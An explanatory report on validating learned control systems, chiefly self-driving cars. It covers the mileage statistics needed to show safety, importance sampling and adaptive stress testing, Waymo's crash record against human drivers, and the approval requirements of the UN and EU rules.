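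Evaluation from records may even reward such advice. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out that a policy of never treating critical patients can get a very high score. Most patients who died had received treatment, so their records do not match the policy and their deaths drop out of the calculation. The lower mortality among patients who received the AI Clinician's doses may partly reflect milder illness. Sicker patients die more often and also receive more treatment, which may make their doses less likely to match.

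In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter et al. (2019) challenged the AI Clinician. Its creators gave more detail in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment of the system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how AI advice affects critical care physicians' treatment choices, and used experts' ratings to judge those choices.

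### Where driving differs

The table compares the four systems with a self-driving car.

| System | How predictable it is | Others who react to it | Fallback | What a failure harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion plasma | Equations describe it well over short times | None | Conventional controller or shutdown | The machine |
| Data-centre cooling | Operating data predicts it well | None | The old control rules | Equipment and online services |
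| Racing drone | Equations describe it well after a small correction | One opponent | End the flight | Drones |
| Sepsis treatment | Patients respond in ways that are hard to predict | Doctors, who adjust other treatments | The doctor's own judgement | The patient |
| Self-driving car | The vehicle is predictable, but people are not | Many drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | Stop or pull over | Passengers and strangers |

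Errors in the simulator used to train TCV's network also had less time to add up than errors in Gigaflow. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10,000 decisions a second, the network's effective horizon was 100 steps, or a hundredth of a second. Gigaflow's settings give an effective horizon of 1,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, or five minutes. In that time a simulated car may meet dozens of other drivers, and an error in how one of them behaves affects what happens afterwards.

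Fifty seconds of flying could correct Swift's simulator because the same errors came back on every lap. Developers could use the same method on a closed track to correct how a simulator models a car's brakes, tyres and steering. It would work much less well for modelling other drivers, because they differ in whether they let a car merge, and what each does depends partly on what the car does first.

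Traffic recordings have the same gap as the sepsis records, since they can't show how people would respond to a policy that edges into spaces human drivers don't enter. But a driving policy is easier to test than a medical one, because the result of a merge is clear within seconds rather than after 90 days, and a company can check a competent policy on the road with a safety driver.

A car's fallback is also less safe. Operators can end a fusion experiment or return a cooling plant to its old rules, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Pulling over is safer, but it may mean crossing other lanes using sensors that may have just failed. PACMAN's rule of sending no command after a sensor fault would also be dangerous in a car, since a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres every second.

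## How can a learned driver be shown to be safe before release?

Developers need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do. No company can drive that far before release, and every change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Instead, developers use simulation to make rare crashes happen often enough to count, they search for the most likely failures, and they release the car in stages to limit the harm if they have misjudged its safety. The strongest public evidence that a self-driving car crashes less than people do comes from data Waymo gathered after release.

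### How far a car must drive without killing anyone

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

Let f be the probability that the car causes a death in any given mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−fn) when f is tiny. If a car as deadly as the average human driver would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its car is no deadlier. Setting e^(−fn) to 0.05 gives

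n = −ln(0.05) / f = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 274 million miles. This is the minimum because it assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Stronger safety claims would require far more driving, though less serious events are much easier to measure because they happen more often.

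| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance a car that really is 20% better must drive to have an 80% chance of showing it. A larger advantage takes fewer miles to show. For example, a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of passing the test after 580 million miles.

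The calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a reliability researcher objects that no company would build a car without precautions that already give some confidence in it, and that test miles add to that confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a car is either five times safer than human drivers or five times deadlier, and that engineers put the chance that it is deadlier at 10%. After 50 million miles without a death, that chance falls to 0.8%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be about 7%. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which has to come from something other than driving.

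### What an update does to the evidence

The 275 million miles must all come from the same version of the driver. When engineers retrain a neural network to handle roundabouts better, they change weights that also affect how it handles pedestrians, so the old record no longer exactly describes the car on the road. On the strictest view, they must start counting miles again from zero.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, and the total reached 271.3 million by June 2026. That is about 17 million miles a month, so one version of the software would have to run unchanged for about 16 months to reach RAND's minimum. If Waymo released a new version every month, a month without a death would rule out only death rates above about 18 per 100 million miles,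 which is 16 times the human rate.

Restarting testing from zero after a small change is too pessimistic, since most of the car's behaviour will be the same. But the developer has to show that the change has only small effects, and altering a few weights can greatly affect how the car behaves in one rare situation. Kalra and Paddock note that as cars improve, confirming each change in performance takes many millions of miles. A developer that updates often therefore needs a test it can repeat in days.

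### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Fast simulation helps. At the speed reported earlier, Gigaflow would cover 275 million miles in under three days. But simulators that render realistic camera images are far slower, so testers also need to waste fewer runs on uneventful driving.

Suppose one in a million simulated merges ends in a crash. If p is the probability of a crash, an estimate of p from n ordinary runs has a relative error of about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires np to be 100, or about 100 crashes in 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, those runs add up to about 32 years of simulated driving.

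Now suppose that the crash happens only when a neighbouring car cuts in sharply and then brakes hard, and that real drivers do each of these one time in a thousand. The testers make the neighbour do each one time in ten. The crash now occurs in 1% of runs, so 10,000 runs, or 28 hours of simulated driving, produce the 100 crashes. To correct for the artificial traffic, the testers count each crash not as 1 but as

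weight = (0.001 / 0.1) × (0.001 / 0.1) = 0.0001

and 1% times 0.0001 gives one in a million again. This method is called *importance sampling*. The weight has the same form as the one that made the sepsis records so unreliable, but here the testers choose the probabilities themselves and can keep the weights of the crashes small.

Testers can do this only for crashes they have thought of. Suppose the car also hits cyclists who swerve, again once in a million runs, and the testers left the cyclists' behaviour unchanged. The true crash rate is then two in a million. About 99 times in 100, a test of 10,000 runs will contain no cyclist crash, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In the remaining case, one cyclist crash with a weight of about 1.2 will raise the estimate to some 60 times the true rate. The method is right on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one can't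 rely on that average.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Nobody can list in advance what each vehicle on a busy road should do, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to make these choices by trial and error. The surrounding vehicles behave as in recordings of real driving most of the time, and the network decides when one of them should try something dangerous, and with what probability.

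Each crash reduces the network's reward in proportion to the crash's weight. A large weight means that the test traffic produces that crash rarely compared with real traffic, and such crashes make the estimate unstable. Training therefore pushes the test traffic towards producing each kind of crash often enough to measure it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the traffic only had to cause as many crashes as possible, because almost all of the experience was uneventful. Feng and colleagues discarded every step in which no crash was near, 99.3% of the total, and joined the remaining steps together. With this method, called *dense* reinforcement learning, the traffic learned to box the car in from several sides.

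On a simulated two-lane motorway, ordinary traffic caused 0.16 crashes per million 400-metre drives, and the trained traffic caused about 3,200. After weighting, the two gave the same crash rate to within the test's precision of about 30%. Ordinary traffic needed 190 million drives to reach that precision, and the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. With equal weights the reduction would have been about 20,000-fold, so the uneven weights removed nine-tenths of the possible gain.

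The team then drove a real Lincoln saloon with open-source driving software on two test tracks in Michigan, adding virtual vehicles to what the car perceived. Estimating the crash rate took 156 runs on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one. The team calculated that reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs on each track. The paper's headline figure of up to 100,000 times faster comes from this comparison.

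This was a landmark in 2023 because it produced a crash rate and not just a collection of crashes. But the rate applies only to the traffic that the researchers modelled. They varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather, roadworks and other conditions for later. Better sampling cannot correct for a simulated pedestrian who behaves unlike a real one, so regulators now ask developers for a credibility assessment of the simulator.

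### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a car before release may care more about how it is most likely to crash than about its exact crash rate. Finding some failure is easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method of the same name that searches for the most probable failure.

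A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's steps or errors in the car's sensors. Its reward has these parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the distance by which the car escaped, if it does not.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the route to a crash with the highest total is the most probable one. Suppose a pedestrian steps out without looking (one chance in 100) just as the camera loses sight of her (one in 1,000). That route has a probability of one in 100,000 and a score of −11.5 before the bonus. A head-on swerve with a probability of one in ten million scores −16.1, so the search selects the pedestrian route, which is also the failure that engineers can do something about.

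Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions, without access to the software's internal workings. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely situation in which one fails and the other does not. They used this version to compare ACAS X with the system it was to replace. A car developer could use the same search to look for new faults after an update.

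*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more probable failures than the tree search used for aircraft did. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the reward can also hinder the search, because a program rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may choose nothing else and never find a crash. Their alternative found crashes in some pedestrian-crossing scenes where other methods failed, without using the distance between car and pedestrian to guide the search.

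A search that finds no failures may have missed some. Lee and colleagues say that methods of this kind generally cannot prove that no failures exist. The estimate of which failure is likeliest is also only as accurate as the probabilities that the engineers assigned to each disturbance.

### How many situations are enough?

Scenario-based testing is a more systematic method, in which engineers write down a set of situations, such as a cyclist passing a parked van in the rain, and check the car in each. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes this method as an alternative to judging cars by total mileage alone. Engineers can repeat exactly the same test after every update.

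It is hard to know how much of the world the set covers. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that sorts the features of a scene into six layers: the shape of the road, its signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. If engineers described each layer with just two features and allowed ten values for each feature, there would be a trillion combinations. The share of combinations tested is a poor guide to safety, because most would be harmless, many would never occur, and a company that tested 99% of them could still miss one that kills people every week.

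Recorded driving offers a better measure of how often a car will meet something new. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events seen. If a fleet has logged 10,000 awkward encounters, and 50 were of kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 0.5%. This estimate depends on how narrowly the kinds are defined. If they are as specific as "a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck", the log will never look complete, whereas it soon will if they are as broad as "pedestrian crossing".

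Scenario tests also lose value when developers train on them. TerraZero's high score on a benchmark full of hazards it had practised, described earlier, is a mild example. Developers can hold some scenarios back, but as they fix the failures they find with them, these scenarios gradually become training material too.

### From the simulator to a few driverless cars

Developers usually start in simulation, move to a closed track, then drive on public roads with a safety driver, and finally run a small service without one. A safety driver makes the evidence harder to interpret, because when the driver takes over, nobody knows for certain whether the car would have crashed. Engineers replay the moment in a simulator to find out. Counting takeovers is a poor substitute, because a takeover isn't a crash and a careful safety driver takes over early. Feng and colleagues compared about 20 takeovers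 per million miles with 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers and concluded that self-driving cars were still substantially less safe, though they acknowledged that critics consider the measure biased.

No earlier test can remove all the uncertainty in launching a driverless service. Kalra and Paddock suggest that pilot studies may be essential for this reason, and the arithmetic supports them. If a car were ten times as deadly as human drivers and its makers didn't know it, it would kill about 11 people over 100 million miles. Over a pilot of one million miles, there is about a 10% chance that it would kill anyone. If its injury rate were also ten times the human average of 0.77 people per million miles, the pilot would probably still expose the problem, because the car would injure nearly eight people.

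Waymo opened its driverless service to the public one city at a time, starting with Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles a year after that, and in 2024 the company started a small service in Austin. Waymo (2026) says it has published the acceptance criteria for its pre-release safety review. The argument built on those criteria is called a safety case.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

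By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The crash counts in the table are derived from Waymo's published figures, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

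| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Among injury crashes between vehicles, the percentage reduction is largest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. The numbers for a single city can be too small to support firm conclusions. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have had only about two over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

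The result also depends on the human drivers chosen for comparison. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its injury rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between its 71% reduction in Phoenix and its 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the benchmark.

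Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injuries would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

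Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead by mixing units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo correctly compares the number of vehicles involved in crashes. Dividing a fleet's crashes by its miles and comparing the result with the national number of crashes per mile makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

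The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many people in old cars. That average is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo has made these streets safer, but a careful driver in a new car sets a higher standard. Insurance claims allow a partial comparison with that standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. No good mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers alone.

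### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

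IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco the reduction across all police-reportable crashes was only 35%, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS did the analysis independently, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. IIHS criticised the federal reporting system because it requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

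*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. A fleet that is unusually good at junctions will have a smaller share of its crashes there. The method can show where automated cars have trouble but not how often they crash, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every way would have the same mix.

Two other criticisms are weaker. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objected that Waymo had covered only 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year, The Verge Today (2026) reports. But the precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes Waymo has had, not on its share of national traffic, and 183 injury crashes are plenty. The other objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. That must help a little, but Waymo counts injuries to anyone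 involved, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injuries.

Quartz (2026) reports a better objection from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Their record is therefore little evidence of how safely they would drive in snow, on country lanes or in a city where the company has never operated.

### Why the record does not settle the question of deaths

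At the national average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the company would be just short of RAND's minimum. That minimum also applies to a single unchanged car, whereas Waymo's total combines the miles of every software version. The national average isn't the right benchmark for city streets either. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

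It counts them together with serious injuries. The evidence for this combined category is strong but rests on three crashes. When Waymo cannot get a police report, it classes the crash's severity as unknown. If three such crashes turned out to belong in the combined category, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which is still very large.

A car that causes so few serious injuries probably causes fewer deaths too, since the same crashes tend to lead to both. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both findings make a lower death rate likely, but they don't rule out a rare software fault that causes no harm for 300 million miles and then kills several people at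 once.

Waymo describes its crash record as a check, after deployment, on the methods it uses to approve a release. It had almost none of this evidence when it carried its first driverless passengers, and a company about to launch its first service today is in the same position. Waymo's record shows that a developer can make the release decision correctly, but not that the next developer, with a different car and its own tests, has done so.

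## What do UN and EU rules require before a self-driving car is approved?

New UN rules require a manufacturer to show that its self-driving car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The company must pass an audit of how it manages safety, submit a structured argument that the car is safe, and support that argument with evidence from simulators, test tracks and public roads. The rules set no maximum crash rate and do not prescribe how to build or train the driving software, so software that learned by trial and error has to meet the same requirements as software that engineers wrote by hand. The EU has its own rules, which since 2022 have allowed driverless vehicles only for certain uses and in small numbers.

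### Two agreements with different effects

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, voted for two texts with the same technical requirements: UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), under a 1998 agreement.

The 1958 Agreement works through *type approval*, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept that approval. According to the European Commission (2025), this lets EU manufacturers follow one set of rules, knowing that the other parties to the agreement will recognise their products.

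The 1998 Agreement has no such mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, each party should start its own process for adopting all or part of a global technical regulation. A party that finds it cannot do so gives the forum written reasons. This arrangement suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says the country will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its regulations, though the text may still influence American regulators. China told UN experts in January that its national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

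| | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Who certifies the vehicle | An approval authority | An authority or the manufacturer, depending on national law |
| Recognition abroad | Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Established, but binding only through national law |

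Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted to establish GTR 26, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation 185 has not yet been adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, and they adopt it automatically unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

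Adoption of the regulation looks likely because large parties such as the EU and Japan support it, but it is not yet certain. Some accounts give a different impression. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* says the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the June vote, and *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, treats January 2027 as settled.

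### How well the car has to drive

The UN texts cover cars, buses and lorries. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they apply both to automated driving systems (ADS) that may ask a person to take over and to those that never do. The manufacturer first describes the car's operational design domain. Within that domain, Sidley reports, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe.

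The general standard is a competent and careful human driver, which is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's comparison. There are no good data on careful drivers alone, so each manufacturer has to work out what such a driver would do.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 17 metres to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. A driver who had slowed to 30 km/h on seeing the van would stop nearly 4 metres before the pedestrian. A self-driving car that hits the pedestrian may still meet the standard if its manufacturer models a careful driver as someone who reacts quickly but stays at 40 km/h, but it fails if a careful driver is one who slows down for parked vans.

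Draft guidance on the rules leaves this choice open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and could combine several approaches without having to rank them. That flexibility makes sense for vehicles as different as a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but it also means two authorities could accept different levels of safety for the same street.

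### Auditing the company

The *safety management system* is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from early development until the last car leaves service. The UN rules require internal and independent external audits of it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the draft guidance authorities would check a company's safety policy, including its principles and objectives, its lines of responsibility, and how it involves staff in a culture of safety. They would also check training plans and the qualifications of people whose decisions affect safety.

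The death in Tempe shows why audits matter. An auditor who asked for Uber's review records would probably have found out how rarely the company reviewed the footage of its safety drivers, which a test of the car's braking would not have revealed.

An audit can also end up checking only paperwork. A company may have a good written procedure for investigating near misses and still ignore most of them, so the auditor has to check separately whether the procedure is adequate and whether staff followed it in real cases.

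The audit is more complicated when one company writes the driving software and another builds the vehicle. In October, the United Kingdom presented a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on approving an automated driving system as a separate unit. Separate approval could spare a supplier from repeating the same assessment for every model of car. But the companies might withhold information from each other, legal responsibility might be unclear, and some tests would still have to take place in the finished vehicle. The earlier example of a policy moved from a simulated car to a Ford van shows why the vehicle matters, since the same steering command produced a much wider turn in the van.

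### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the pedestrian behind the van, part of a safety case might read as follows.

1. *Claim.* In daylight and on dry roads, the car protects pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles at least as well as a careful driver would.
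2. *Supporting claims.* The cameras detect a partly hidden person in time, the policy slows down near parked vans, and the brakes stop the car within the expected distance.
3. *Evidence.* The company supplies detection rates from recorded images, results from thousands of simulated crossings, and measurements from runs with a dummy on a track.
4. *Argument.* The company explains why these tests represent the crossings that the car will meet, and why the remaining risk is reasonable.

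The argument in step 4 is the hardest part to judge. The case may fail even if every test result in step 3 is correct, for example because the company tested its cars only around adults and they will drive past a primary school.

Regulation 185 requires evidence of *coverage*, the degree to which the tests represent the conditions that the car will face. Foretellix quotes a paragraph that requires the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" for coverage of the operational design domain. The tests must include ordinary driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as the loss of a sensor. They must also include conditions at and beyond the edge of the domain, where the car should recognise that it can no longer drive safely.

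The manufacturer proposes the measure and the target, and the authority judges whether they are adequate. The share of possible combinations tested is a poor guide, as explained earlier. The manufacturer would make a better case by showing which conditions are common or dangerous and explaining why the untested ones resemble those it tested.

The regulation requires test evidence from three sources, including driving on real roads. Foretellix says that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation, but the paragraphs it quotes support only the narrower conclusion that mileage is not enough without an account of coverage.

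### Tests by the manufacturer and by the authority

The test evidence comes from virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads. Assessors judge whether the combined results support the safety case, so a company can cover a gap in one kind of test with evidence from another.

An authority doesn't have to accept the manufacturer's results as they stand and, according to Sidley, may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. These tests can expose a false or careless claim, but they are too few to measure a low crash rate. If a car completes 20 crossings without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An assessor learns more by choosing conditions that the manufacturer did not know in advance and checking whether the simulator predicted the result.

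The UN rules depend less on fixed tests than most vehicle regulations do. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Countries are also still working on a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists for possible adoption in March 2027. If Regulation 185 enters into force in January, the first authorities to use it will have only a draft of that guidance.

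### Checking the simulator

A simulated test is useful only if the simulator is accurate enough for that test, and a *credibility assessment* checks whether it is. An annex to UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, already contains principles for these assessments. The new rules apply the idea to self-driving cars. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must also demonstrate the credibility of track and road tests.

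The example of the pedestrian behind the van, with invented figures, illustrates the assessment. The manufacturer has simulated the crossing thousands of times and now repeats one version on a track, with a dummy that emerges when the car is 15 metres away.

**Management of models and data.** The assessor first has to know what the company tested. The company records which versions of the simulator and driving software it used, and where it got the data for its models of the cameras, tyres and brakes. If the simulated car ran the June software and the track car ran the August software, a difference between their results may come from the software rather than the simulator. The company also records which track runs engineers used to tune the simulator, because agreement with those runs is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

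**Checking the code.** Next, the company shows that the simulator's code calculates what its designers intended. Errors can be purely numerical. Suppose the simulator updates the car's position ten times a second and assumes a constant speed between updates. A braking car slows continuously, so the simulator overestimates its braking distance from 40 km/h by about half a metre. With a hundred updates a second, the error falls to about 5 centimetres. Engineers can find this mistake without a track by shortening the time step and seeing whether the answer changes.

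**Comparison with physical tests.** The car then drives towards the dummy at 40 km/h, and engineers compare the run with the simulation.

| | Simulator | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Braking | 8 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 11.0 m | 13.3 m |
| Gap left in front of the dummy | 4.0 m | 1.7 m |

The simulator overstates the gap by more than 2 metres, but a comparison of passes and failures would miss this error because the car passes in both cases. At 45 km/h, with the same delays and braking, the simulated car would stop 1.5 metres short of the dummy, while the real one would hit it at about 15 km/h.

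The longer delay accounts for about half of the difference, so the simulated cameras or computer may respond too quickly. Weaker braking accounts for the rest, which suggests a fault in the model of the tyres or brakes. The engineers correct both models and test them with new runs.

**Uncertainty.** Even a corrected simulator will not match every run. Suppose that in ten new runs its errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, a car that stops half a metre from the pedestrian in simulation would hit the pedestrian in reality about one time in 20. The company could count a simulated run as a pass only if the car leaves a gap of at least 0.9 metres, which cuts the chance to about one in 700. But ten runs are too few to show how often large errors occur, so the second figure depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve.

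**Scope of valid use.** Finally, the company states the conditions under which its comparison of the simulation with physical tests holds. If the track runs took place in daylight on dry tarmac, at 30 to 50 km/h and with an adult dummy, they don't validate a simulation of a child running into the road on a wet night. The company can gather more physical evidence, base its argument on other tests, or leave those conditions out of the car's operational design domain.

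The track run also can't test how the simulator models people, only how it models the car, because the dummy follows a programmed path. For example, the dummy won't step back in alarm when a car passes close behind it, as a person might. To check how the simulator models people, a company needs recordings of real pedestrians near moving cars.

Training by trial and error also pushes a policy towards manoeuvres that the simulator wrongly rewards. Suppose engineers checked the simulator against physical tests using an older policy that stopped for every pedestrian. Those results would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for a new policy that squeezes past pedestrians. The physical tests should therefore include the manoeuvres that the new policy chooses, especially those the old one avoided.

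No single tolerance would suit every test. An error of 2 metres hardly matters for a car 60 metres behind a lorry, but it decides the result behind the van. Governments plan to allow simulation under other vehicle regulations but have yet to agree on some of these points. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports a workshop in May at which most participants wanted to build on the text for automated driving. They had not yet settled how to treat uncertainty, safety margins and levels of credibility, or what skills an auditor needs.

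### Monitoring after approval

The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in service after approval. It must investigate safety-related events, report critical and significant ones to the authorities, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each car has a recorder that stores data on the automated system, and the manufacturer must help investigators interpret the data.

Serious crashes are too rare in a small fleet to give early warning, so regulators are also looking at near misses and risky behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October, based on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, on distance, a randomly chosen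 crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

Those are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, and an indicator catches 80% of crashes while wrongly flagging 10% of normal driving. It would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for every crash it caught. Such an indicator is more useful for detecting that a whole fleet has started following other vehicles too closely than for judging any one incident.

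### The EU's own rules

The EU adopted type-approval rules for driverless vehicles in 2022, four years before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking without a driver. The first includes robotaxis confined to a mapped part of a city, but none of the three includes a privately owned car that drives itself anywhere. EU countries keep the right to regulate where and how approved vehicles operate.

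The EU rules define an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. At least as worded, this is an easier standard than the UN's careful driver, because the comparison includes people who drive badly. Otherwise the two systems have much in common. The EU rules rely on scenarios for normal, critical and failure conditions, require a safety management system, and make the manufacturer report on vehicles in use. They also contain criteria for judging a manufacturer's results, especially those from simulation. The Commission's reason is that automated driving systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone to show they are safe.

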